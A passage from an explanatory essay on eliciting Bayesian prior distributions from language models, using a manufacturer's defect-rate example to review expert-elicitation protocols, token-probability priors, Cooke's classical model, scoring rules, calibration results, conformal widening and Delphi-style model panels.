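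Quantiles still have the practical advantage that people can read them. Some distributions have parameters on a logarithmic scale, so Renda and colleagues had to warn models that entering 30 for a price of about 30 dollars would imply a median of 10 trillion dollars. A manufacturer would notice that error at once in a list of quantiles but could easily miss it in a list of parameters. Even correct parameters can be hard to judge. In *LLM-Prior*, a model told that a coin favoured heads returned Beta(18, 2), the mirror image of the engineer's prior. Most readers would need a calculator to see that its 95% interval runs from about 74% to 99% heads.

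### Telling the model to act like an expert

If a model has read about expert protocols, mentioning one may be enough. Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Had Enough of Experts?* with models that are now old, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They asked the models questions that earlier researchers had put to six psychologists about the typical size of effects and correlations in their specialities. They told each model to play a single expert, a conference of experts or a non-expert, with or without a reference to SHELF.

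Varying the branch of psychology in which the models played experts made no noticeable difference. But several models gave more cautious distributions, with more weight on extreme values, when they played an expert, simulated a conference or used the SHELF protocol. Mistral 7B's distributions had the same tail weight every time. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with those of the real experts. GPT-4 gave a symmetrical hump, while the others gave "bathtub" curves, which put more probability at the two ends than in the middle. If those models had been required to state their quartiles, they might have flagged this shape as odd.

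On a separate set of 25 questions about proportions, in fields from healthcare to marketing, models differed greatly in how confident their priors were. Llama models gave less confident priors than GPT models, and Mistral 7B sometimes gave a first parameter of 1,000 or more. With a prior like that for velter rings, inspecting a hundred parts would barely change the estimate. Confidence did not clearly differ between fields, which suggests that it reflected the model's general tendencies more than its knowledge of the subject.

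So these models could adopt the vocabulary of an expert protocol, and sometimes its caution, without getting closer to what experts believed. Mentioning SHELF in a prompt is also much less than following it, which involves asking separate questions and challenging each answer.

In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT to suggest priors for two problems, predicting heart disease and predicting the strength of concrete. The prompt required at least two sets of priors, one moderately and one weakly informative, with a justification for every number and a confidence score for each set.

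The models got the direction of every effect right, such as more water weakening concrete, but the widths of their priors were much less reliable. On heart disease, all three models put 60% or 65% of their confidence in their moderately informative set of priors. Riegler and colleagues then measured how surprising the data were under each set, where lower scores are better. Claude's moderate set scored 2.15 against 1.07 for its other set, and Gemini's scored 4.04 against 1.55. ChatGPT's moderate set scored better than its alternative, but only because the alternative was extremely wide. On concrete, the moderate sets were better for Claude and Gemini but far worse for ChatGPT.

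Asking for several sets is still useful because it gives the manufacturer alternatives to test, but he shouldn't use the model's own confidence scores to choose between them. The justifications also need care. The prompt told the models to simulate consulting the literature, so a reply that cited a famous heart study was not evidence that the model had looked anything up. Riegler and colleagues wonder whether this instruction made the models recall strong textbook effects that didn't fit the dataset. The mismatch may also be partly due to the data, since 46% of the people in the heart dataset had the disease, far more than in the general population.

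### Building a prior from token probabilities

Models write in *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Before writing each one, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a model answers "9%", it may also have given substantial probability to "5%" and "12%". One can build a prior from these probabilities instead of asking the model to describe its uncertainty.

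Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, did this for correlations, which run from −1 to 1. They asked GPT-4o for a single number in a fixed format, then collected the most probable tokens at each position in that number. They multiplied the probabilities along each combination of tokens to get a probability for each possible answer. They then added the probabilities of different spellings of the same value, such as "0.65" and ".65", dropped impossible values and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

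The result is a set of spikes, because the model can only write certain numbers. To get a smooth curve, they replaced each spike with a bell curve:

f(r) = (1/Z) × Σ p_j × N(r; r_j, σ²)

Here r_j is a possible answer, p_j is its probability, N is a bell curve centred on r_j with standard deviation σ, and Z makes the total probability one. They chose σ = 0.4 using 300 correlations whose true values they knew.

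On 2,096 other pairs of variables, the 95% intervals from this prior contained the true correlation 89.2% of the time, compared with 49.1% when GPT-4o stated a mean and a standard deviation instead. Most of this improvement came from tuning σ against known answers. With a standard smoothing rule in place of the tuned σ, intervals from the same token probabilities contained the true correlation only 59.9% of the time. A similar adjustment might also have improved the intervals from the stated standard deviations, so the comparison doesn't establish that token probabilities reveal uncertainty missing from the model's stated answers.

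The standard deviations GPT-4o stated were poor, and 74% of them were 0.1. When Gong and Castro Fernandez replaced the variable names with random strings, it predicted a correlation of zero for all 50 pairs but still gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 46 of them. The random names gave no information about how the variables were related, so the standard deviations should have been much larger. Gong and Castro Fernandez suggest that GPT-4o was instead estimating the standard deviation of a correlation across samples of 100 cases, which is about 0.1 when the true correlation is zero. A user who wants the model's uncertainty about the true value should ask for it explicitly. Renda and colleagues did, but some of the priors they elicited were still far too narrow.

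Researchers disagree about which source to trust. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites Hu and Levy's argument that token probabilities are more faithful than asking a model about its probabilities. But *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict the spread of people's answers to questions, found that stated distributions were much more accurate than token probabilities for every tested model that had been trained to follow instructions. However, predicting the spread of opinion in a population is somewhat different from expressing uncertainty about a single fact.

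A token probability is the chance that the model will write a particular token. A model might be nearly certain to write "9%" as its best guess even if it has very little information about velter rings. Many commercial models also don't reveal token probabilities.

### Variation between wordings

Another way to get a distribution is to ask for a single answer many times and count the replies. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compares this method, using five answers, with asking for a distribution outright three times and averaging the results. With five answers, the smallest possible probability above zero is 20%, so rare outcomes either don't appear or look common. A larger problem is that variation between replies isn't the same as the uncertainty stated in each one.

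Suppose the manufacturer words his question in three ways and gets priors with means of 5%, 9% and 13%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. If he gives the three priors equal weight and combines them, then:

total variance = average variance within replies + variance between their means

The first term is 4 and the second is about 10.7, so the total variance is about 14.7. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 3.8 points, which is larger than the standard deviation of any single reply. Most of the combined spread comes from differences in wording.

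If the three wordings mean the same thing, variation between them shows that the model's answer is unstable. It doesn't show that the model's answers reflect how limited its information is. If one wording contains "defective" and another contains "fails inspection", the model may be answering two different questions, and the manufacturer should decide which one he means. He should also repeat each wording several times in fresh conversations.

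Agreement between repeated answers is also weak evidence that they are accurate. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* distinguishes reproducibility from accuracy. An answer can be highly reproducible, as GPT-4o's habitual 0.1 was, without being accurate. *AutoElicit* combines the priors from 100 rewordings, which makes the result depend less on one phrasing. But Zou and Liu found that paraphrases tend to share errors, and combining the priors can't remove shared errors.

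It is best to report the two kinds of spread separately. In this example, the manufacturer would record that the model's stated margin of error is typically a few points, and that rewording the question moves its estimate by up to eight points.

### Which human remedies carry over

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found overconfidence in eleven models, whose 95% intervals contained the truth only 9–44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

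They also report what they call anchoring towards low values. On questions about percentages in the NHANES health survey, the models' median prediction was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. This differs from the effect O'Hagan measured, because nobody had shown the models a low number first. Renda and colleagues found that models tended to overestimate in all three datasets, so raising every answer by a fixed amount would be a mistake.

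The manufacturer can test for the anchoring O'Hagan describes. In one conversation, he asks the model for the probability that more than 20% of the rings are defective, then the probability that more than 5% are. In a fresh conversation, he reverses the order. To test whether the choice of categories affects the probabilities, he can split "more than 15%" into two bins and see whether their total is higher than the probability the model gave the single bin. He would need to run each test several times.

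Unlike with a human expert, the manufacturer can also ask the model for each quantile in a fresh conversation, so that no answer anchors the next. But the answers may then contradict each other, with a lower quartile above the median, for example, and the model loses the benefit of having thought about the limits first. It makes sense to try both arrangements and see whether the fitted prior changes.

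O'Hagan's general advice to people is to slow down and think. For models, the nearest equivalent is more reasoning before the answer. Hobor and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that higher effort didn't consistently improve accuracy. It produced wider intervals, but they were no better calibrated.

SHELF experts also review a dossier of evidence beforehand, so that recent or memorable cases don't dominate their judgement. Giving a model web search is a crude version of this. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, search made the estimates worse overall. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. With search, the estimates also no longer reflect only the assumptions the model brought to the task. A fixed dossier has the same drawback, but the manufacturer knows what is in it.

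Some steps of the human procedure are easier with models. SHELF begins by training experts in probability, and Selby and colleagues found that even ChatGPT 3.5 already knew about SHELF and the roulette method. Challenging the limits takes only one more message. But the manufacturer should keep the answers from before and after each challenge and check that any change goes in the direction of the model's stated reasons. If a model says its upper limit was too low and then lowers it, he should discard the revision and ask again.

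## Scoring the answers against known facts

A fitted prior may look reasonable and still be much too narrow. One supplier isn't enough to show this, so the manufacturer needs several *seed questions*, whose answers he knows or will soon learn. He might ask the model to estimate the defect rates of past suppliers whose deliveries he has inspected, then check whether the true rates fall between the model's quantiles as often as the quantiles imply.

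### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician formerly at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method of scoring human experts this way. The method, called the *classical model*, is a procedure for weighting experts.

For each seed question, the expert states 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give an example of an expert who does badly on ten questions. Suppose she is the manufacturer's engineer:

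| Where the truth fell | Expected share (p) | Observed share (s) | s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below her 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.162 |
| Above her 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.538 |

The last column adds up to about 0.75. This sum is the relative entropy between the observed and expected shares, and it is zero when they match. Cooke's statistic multiplies it by twice the number of questions, N:

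T = 2N × Σ s_k × ln(s_k / p_k)

Here T is 20 × 0.75 = 15.0. If the engineer's quantiles were right and the questions were independent, T would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the probability of a value at least this large would be 0.002. That probability, a p-value, is her *statistical accuracy* score. Scores near 1 are good, and analysts often treat scores below 0.05 as poor.

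Hanea and Nane point out that the chi-square approximation is rough with only ten questions. But the engineer's calibration also looks poor when calculated directly. If her 90% intervals were well calibrated, the chance of six or more of the ten true values falling outside them would be about 1 in 7,000.

Small differences in the score mean little. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who reached it, and another who gave the same intervals but whose medians exactly equalled the true value on four questions. The second expert scored 0.39, because a true value equal to the median counts towards the lower bin. Caution also barely lowers the score. An expert whose ten intervals all contain the true value, five times above the median and five times below, scores 0.55 however wide the intervals are.

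Cooke therefore adds an *information score*, which rewards narrow distributions. For one question it is

I = Σ p_k × ln(p_k / r_k)

where r_k is the fraction of the plausible range that bin k takes up. The plausible range covers every expert's quantiles and the truth, plus a margin of 10% at each end. On a range from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. An expert can raise this score just by putting the quantiles closer together, whether or not they are right.

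An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, and the analyst picks the cut-off that gives this average the best combined score. In practice, the weights depend mostly on statistical accuracy. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* lists scores for eleven experts on invasive fish in Lake Erie. Their information scores ranged from 0.61 to 1.47, and their statistical accuracy from 0.000002 to 0.76. The expert with the highest statistical accuracy received all the weight.

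A manufacturer could weight several language models in the same way. Combining them should help less than combining people, since Zou and Liu found that models from different companies make much the same errors.

### The method's record with people

Human experts are often badly calibrated too, meaning their stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate.

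Testing whether performance weighting improves the final answer is harder, because the true answers to the target questions rarely become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used the seed questions instead. For each study, they calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over all such splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be 0.001.

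The combined score of performance weights was 3.4 times that of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on held-out questions. On the held-out questions, performance weights were less statistically accurate than equal weights but scored higher overall because their distributions were about twice as informative. The case for them therefore depends on accepting Cooke's product as the right measure.

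Other researchers got weaker results. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same technique and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five of each. The experts deserve equal weight, and their average forecast is 50%. But if an analyst leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head likewise gives that head a 32% chance, so the weighted forecast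 scores worse than it should on every toss.

This is a good objection to Clemen's technique, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Cooke was evaluating his own method, and the count falls from 26 of 33 to 23 if one includes splits of every size. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, raises a different problem. Seed questions often share a cause, such as a bad harvest that affects several regions. A random split puts some of the affected questions in each half, so it can reward experts who happened to be right about that harvest.

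### Scoring rules

A manufacturer with one model doesn't need weights for combining answers, and can ask the model hundreds of seed questions. Cooke's p-value is awkward to use with that many questions because it measures the strength of the evidence for an error, not the error's size. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain the truth 86% of the time, with hits and misses split evenly on either side of the median. It would score 0.66 on 100 questions and 0.001 on 1,000, even though its intervals are equally good.

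A proper scoring rule measures the size of the error. Let S(F, y) be the penalty for reporting distribution F when the true value is y. The rule is proper if, whenever y is drawn from a distribution G, no report has a lower expected penalty than G. The manufacturer is using the rule to measure the answers, not to reward them, so it doesn't matter here whether the model is optimizing its score.

For a single quantile, the usual choice is the *quantile loss*, or pinball loss. *SPECTRA* (2026), a paper on energy forecasting, gives it in this form for a stated quantile q at level τ (tau):

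loss = max(τ × (y − q), (τ − 1) × (y − q))

Suppose a model gives 15% as its 95% quantile for the defect rate. If the truth is 9%, the loss is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. If the truth is 20%, the loss is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. Raising the answer by one point adds 0.05 to the loss whenever the truth is lower and subtracts 0.95 whenever the truth is higher. These effects balance on average when the truth has a 95% chance of being lower, so the real 95% quantile gives the lowest expected loss.

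The *interval score* does the same for a whole interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α:

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the interval, if the truth is outside)

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each percentage point between the true value and the nearest end of an interval that misses it adds 20 to the score. An interval from 5% to 15% scores 10 if the true defect rate is 12%, and 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 if it is 17%. A wider interval from 2% to 20% scores 18 either way. Lower scores are better, so the narrow interval is the better choice only if it rarely misses. The interval score is the sum of the quantile losses at the two ends, multiplied by 2/α.

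*Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, distinguishes calibration from *sharpness*, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. The interval score combines both in one number, so it helps to also report *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the truth. Colson and Cooke give a reason not to rely on summed scores alone. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of heads on every toss gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or every time.

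### How often models' intervals contain the truth

Hobor and colleagues asked eleven models 400 questions, 100 from each of four sources: personality surveys, NHANES, national health statistics and Glassdoor job data. One question asked what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The correct answers were unpublished statistics that the researchers had calculated from raw data. Nine of the models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could reason before answering. The other two served as controls.

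The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. The controls were about as overconfident as the rest. Larger models generally did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, and its median error was about 23% of the true value. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 9.5% and about 90%. The best guesses were still informative, since on questions about percentages they beat a fixed guess of 50% in 88.9% of cases for personality and 60.9% for NHANES.

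Some models declined many questions or asked for clarification. This may be sensible, but it makes the comparison less fair, because a model that answers only easy questions will look more accurate than it is.

Later results are better but still well short of the target. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical forecasts, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. The models could search an archive of news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, 61.5%. For most models, coverage was above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10 but below 65% when it was over 100,000.

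Asking a model for a higher confidence level doesn't widen its intervals enough. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small models on rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the true value 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% intervals and 64% when it asked for 99% intervals. The newer models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested widened their intervals at higher levels, but their coverage fell further short of the requested level as that level rose. Naming a level still helps. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3% when the prompt specified 90% and 68.2% when it specified no level.

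Most of the intervals that miss the true value may be too narrow rather than badly centred. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data-science agents, 72% of the 95% intervals that missed the true effect were roughly centred on it but too narrow. Those agents had data to analyse, however, so the result may not apply to priors.

Overconfidence varies a great deal among recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models how confident they were in their answers to research questions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 90% or more, its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% of those answers were right. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the figures were 94.5% and 94.8%. A more capable model isn't always better calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 71.7% of questions and a much smaller open model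 on 65.7%, but Gemini's average calibration error was twice as large.

### More reasoning and web search

GPT-5.2 was one exception to Hobor and colleagues' overall finding that more reasoning didn't consistently help. Its median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium, then hardly changed at high. Other models appeared to do better at low effort, but this was misleading. DeepSeek's reasoning model failed to give a valid answer to 88.8% of questions at that setting because it used up its allowance before replying, and the few questions it answered were easier.

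Qin and Andriushchenko got more encouraging results with some of the same models. This table shows the coverage of 90% intervals when the prompt included background information:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

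This may be because reasoning helps when the prompt contains something to reason about. A model can work out a forecast from background facts, but it can't deduce how an obscure subgroup answered a health survey. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scored models' confidence in their answers, GPT-5 improved from low to standard effort but not from standard to high. Medium effort therefore seems a reasonable default, and the manufacturer can check on his own seed questions whether more is worth paying for.

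The two studies also found different effects from search. In Hobor and colleagues' trial, which used 25 questions from each source, models with web search beat the same models without it only 39.8% of the time. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, and its gain could have been due to chance. Qin and Andriushchenko found that access to news articles generally improved coverage, especially for weaker models. News articles often contain facts directly relevant to a forecast. A web search for an unpublished survey statistic is more likely to find a similar figure for a different group, which could mislead a model that already had a good estimate.

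### Widening the intervals afterwards

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, one can use seed questions to work out how much to widen them. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods for doing this. Hobor and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. For each of n seed questions, divide the distance between the model's best guess and the truth by the width of its stated interval.
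2. Sort these ratios from smallest to largest.
3. For 95% coverage, take the ratio in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new question, multiply the stated width by this ratio, then go that far above and below the best guess.

Suppose the ratio is 2, and a model's best guess for the velter rings is 9% with an interval from 7% to 11%. The stated width is 4 points, so the new interval extends 8 points on each side of the best guess, from 1% to 17%.

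This brought coverage close to 95% for most models and subjects but made the intervals very wide. The ratios were typically between 2 and 5. Hobor and colleagues describe the method as widening the intervals by these ratios, but their formula adds the multiplied width on both sides of the guess, so the new intervals are four to ten times as wide. Intervals that wide would be little use for many purchasing decisions.

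Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 seed questions for each model and subject, but guaranteeing 95% coverage takes at least 19. With 15, step 3 requires the 16th ratio out of 15, which doesn't exist, and even the largest ratio guarantees only about 94% coverage. With 19 to 38 questions, the method always picks the largest ratio, so one unusually large miss determines the width of every later interval. Their calibration sets had no more than 30 questions, which may partly explain why the intervals grew so much.

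Epstein and colleagues had 500 calibration questions. A similar method brought their models close to the requested coverage and more than halved the interval score for 99% intervals, so the wider intervals were clearly worthwhile in that case.

The guarantee holds only if the seed questions and the new question are *exchangeable*, roughly as if drawn at random from the same pool. It also applies to the average over many questions, not to velter rings in particular. Even a change in how the model runs can break it. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested four small models on multiple-choice questions, where the method gives a set of answers instead of an interval. Coverage almost exactly matched the 70% target when calibration and testing used the same model settings, such as sampling temperature, but fell by 15 to 22 points on average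 when the settings differed.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

Every score so far measures whether a stated prior is accurate, but an audit of hidden assumptions depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that the model actually uses it to make decisions. Suppose a model states a prior of Beta(10, 190) for the velter rings, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 8.4%, and bases all its decisions on it. If the true rate is 15%, the stated prior is inaccurate but faithful, and it shows the manufacturer which assumption to correct.

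Recalibration can hide that information. If past misses lead him to widen the interval to between 0.1% and 17.6%, it may be a better guide to the supplier, since it now contains the true rate. But this is also the interval for Beta(1, 19), a much weaker prior that inspection results would shift much more. The model is still using Beta(10, 190), so anyone who took the widened interval for its assumption would expect inspection results to change its estimate more than they do.

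Widening the stated intervals could also make the record more faithful, if the model states narrower intervals than it uses. Epstein and colleagues found a hint of this in GPT-4o-mini. Intervals built from its token probabilities had coverage of 85% to 90%, compared with 59% to 64% for its stated intervals. They suggest that the model answers as if it had access to only part of its own distribution. But wider intervals raise coverage however they are produced, and at the 90% level the token-based intervals had a worse interval score than the stated ones. Coverage alone can't show which set is closer to the prior the model uses, so both sets need to be compared with the model's decisions.

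Researchers sometimes call an estimate "calibrated" when it matches the model's own answers. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) predicted intervals from a model's internal activity and checked them against the model's repeated answers. The intervals contained close to the intended share of those answers, but this check didn't measure whether the answers were true.

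The manufacturer should therefore keep both intervals, using the original for the audit and the recalibrated one to decide whether to buy the rings.

### Do seed scores carry over to a new task?

Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Hanea and Nane consider this one of the method's main assumptions and see no reason to expect good performance on one kind of task to carry over to another. They recommend seed questions on the same subject and in the same format as the target questions, ideally about events that haven't happened yet. In 1988, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found that experts' results on general-knowledge questions didn't predict their results in their own field, so a quiz about world capitals would be a poor test of a model's knowledge of defect rates.

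On a truly new task, the best seed questions may come from a neighbouring subject. Hanea and Nane describe a parasite that had appeared in a new species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. For velter rings, similar questions would cover other small metal parts from the same supplier and velter-like parts from other suppliers.

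There is good evidence that models' calibration changes with the task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model picked 87 open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of settling each one. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine conjectures (10.3%). The estimates scored worse than a forecast of 50% for every problem. They were still useful for ranking the problems, since the model settled three of the eight it rated at 80–89% but only two of the 42 it rated at 50–59%.

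*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) found an error in the opposite direction when it asked models whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The models' average forecasts ranged from 65.8% to 71.4%, but 75.4% of the trials were completed. A correction learned from the conjectures would have made these forecasts much worse.

More seed questions won't fix a poor match, and they may add less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten. Clemen thought that more than ten were probably necessary, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), and Hanea and Nane now argue for at least 15. But in three studies where seed questions covered similar quantities in different regions and periods, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried only as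 much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. By his formula, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones. Asking a model about 500 batches from one factory could therefore be much less informative than asking it 500 independent questions.

The manufacturer can test whether the scores carry over to a new product by leaving out each known product in turn. For example, he could work out the widening ratio from seals and bearings, apply it to springs, and check the coverage. He should keep the wording and the model's settings the same throughout. If coverage is good for every product he leaves out, he has some reason to expect it to be good for velter rings. If it is terrible for some of them, he would do better to inspect more rings.

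## Running feedback rounds

Once a model has stated a prior, the manufacturer can show it feedback and ask whether it would revise that prior. Questioners have long done this with human experts by showing them the consequences of their answers or other experts' anonymous answers, or by bringing them together for a discussion.

Showing people the consequences of their answers helps catch numbers that don't match what they believe. The engineer in the SHELF interview gave quartiles that led to a Beta(2, 18) prior. She may find that curve hard to judge, but she has seen plenty of boxes of rings, so the questioner can instead simulate boxes of 100 rings from her prior and show her the defect counts. Five such boxes might contain 3, 6, 8, 14 and 19 defective rings. If she finds 19 absurd, her prior gives too much probability to high defect rates. The questioner can also check the prior's weight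 by asking how she would change her estimate if ten rings all passed inspection. Under Beta(2, 18), the estimate would fall from 10% to 6.7%. If she would lower it to 3%, the prior carries too much weight.

Other people's answers can fill gaps in one expert's knowledge. In the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts privately give estimates and reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their estimates. *IDEA* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a version with two rounds of private estimates and a facilitated discussion in between. The experts don't have to agree, because the analyst combines their second estimates with a formula.

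SHELF relies more on discussion. Experts explain their first answers to each other, which can reveal evidence some of them lacked or differences in how they understood the question. They then agree on what a "rational impartial observer" might believe after hearing them all.

### What rounds do for people

*Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reports that discussion can improve individual estimates and usually improves the group's. Data from IDEA studies suggest that experts stay close to their first answers and move only when they hear a good reason. In one small test of SHELF, three experts' group judgement was better than their initial estimates. But Hanea and colleagues think there is too little evidence to say which form of feedback is most reliable. Hanea and Hemming have both worked on IDEA, so more tests by other people would be useful.

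Groups can also make estimates worse. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan warns that junior experts may defer to senior ones and that a forceful speaker may dominate without knowing more. In *groupthink*, the search for agreement makes the group overconfident. If a facilitator pushes people into a consensus, the distribution may represent nobody's beliefs. A group distribution narrower than the spread of the first answers is a warning sign if nothing in the discussion justifies the extra confidence. Anonymous feedback reduces the influence of status and personality but gives experts less chance to question each other's evidence.

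### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced both the experts and the facilitator with language models. The procedure has five steps:

1. An analyst defines the quantity, collects the evidence and writes five personas. For cybersecurity questions, these included a malware engineer, a threat analyst and a compliance officer.
2. Each persona answers separately, giving an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
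3. A mediator model summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming anyone or recommending a number.
4. Each persona sees the summary and either revises its estimate or confirms it, with a short justification.
5. The process stops after a set number of rounds, and the analyst takes the mean or median. A traditional Delphi study may instead continue until the answers converge.

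In their main tests, on three cybersecurity benchmarks, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from other agents' results. For panels of GPT-5.1 and panels of Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Predicting the average of the other results gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. The panels estimated their own uncertainty much less reliably, and their plausible ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time.

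These benchmark panels answered only once and received no feedback, so the results show that the models could use the evidence well, but not whether a second round would help.

Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three studies of human experts. In one of those studies, by Murray and colleagues, two human panels had estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware successfully with an AI model's help. The panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1 differed from the same panel by 12.8.

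For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts about ransomware. The models' probability estimates were close to the experts', but their count estimates were sometimes far apart. The experts' median estimate of how many groups would carry out attacks with the most capable AI was 30, while GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175.

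The last comparison was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' median of 120 mm, so close agreement between two models doesn't mean they agree with experts.

These three comparisons cannot show whether the second round made the estimates more accurate, because nobody knows the true answers. But repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took only 11 minutes and cost about $11, whereas a three-round human Delphi study typically takes three to four months.

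### Several personas of one model

A persona is a prompt instruction that can change which arguments a model writes, but every persona of a model uses the same weights, with the same gaps and mistakes from training. Personas of one model therefore mostly lack the separate knowledge that people with different careers may have, unless each persona receives different evidence.

In the ransomware study, feedback cut the average difference between personas of the same model from 2.4 points to 0.5. The difference between the same persona on two different models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Each panel contained only one model, so GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 never saw each other's answers, but one would still expect the panels to have moved much closer together if feedback had moved both towards the truth. The personas instead mainly converged on their own model's answer. Lorenz and Fritz therefore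 recommend using the first-round spread, or the disagreement between models, as a guide to uncertainty.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested GPT-5.5 Chat in three personas, a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The personas judged whether a text supported a claim, saw each other's arguments and answered again. Their second-round arguments were mostly close to their first-round ones, and their errors were strongly correlated. The persona that spoke first tended to pull the panel towards the verdict its role favoured, which closely resembles dominance in a human group. Rewriting the personas helped only a little, and 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every version of the prompts.

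Personas may be especially bad at correcting each other. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models more readily accept a wrong answer if they were already likely to give it. Another copy of the same model is likely to suggest those same wrong answers.

One can estimate how much independent information a panel contains. If n panelists' errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the effective number of votes is

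n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five panelists provide fewer than five independent votes if they tend to make the same errors, and only one if they always do. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, five judges from one family would provide 1.6 independent votes, and five from different families would provide 2.1. Five personas of a single model would probably provide fewer than 1.6.

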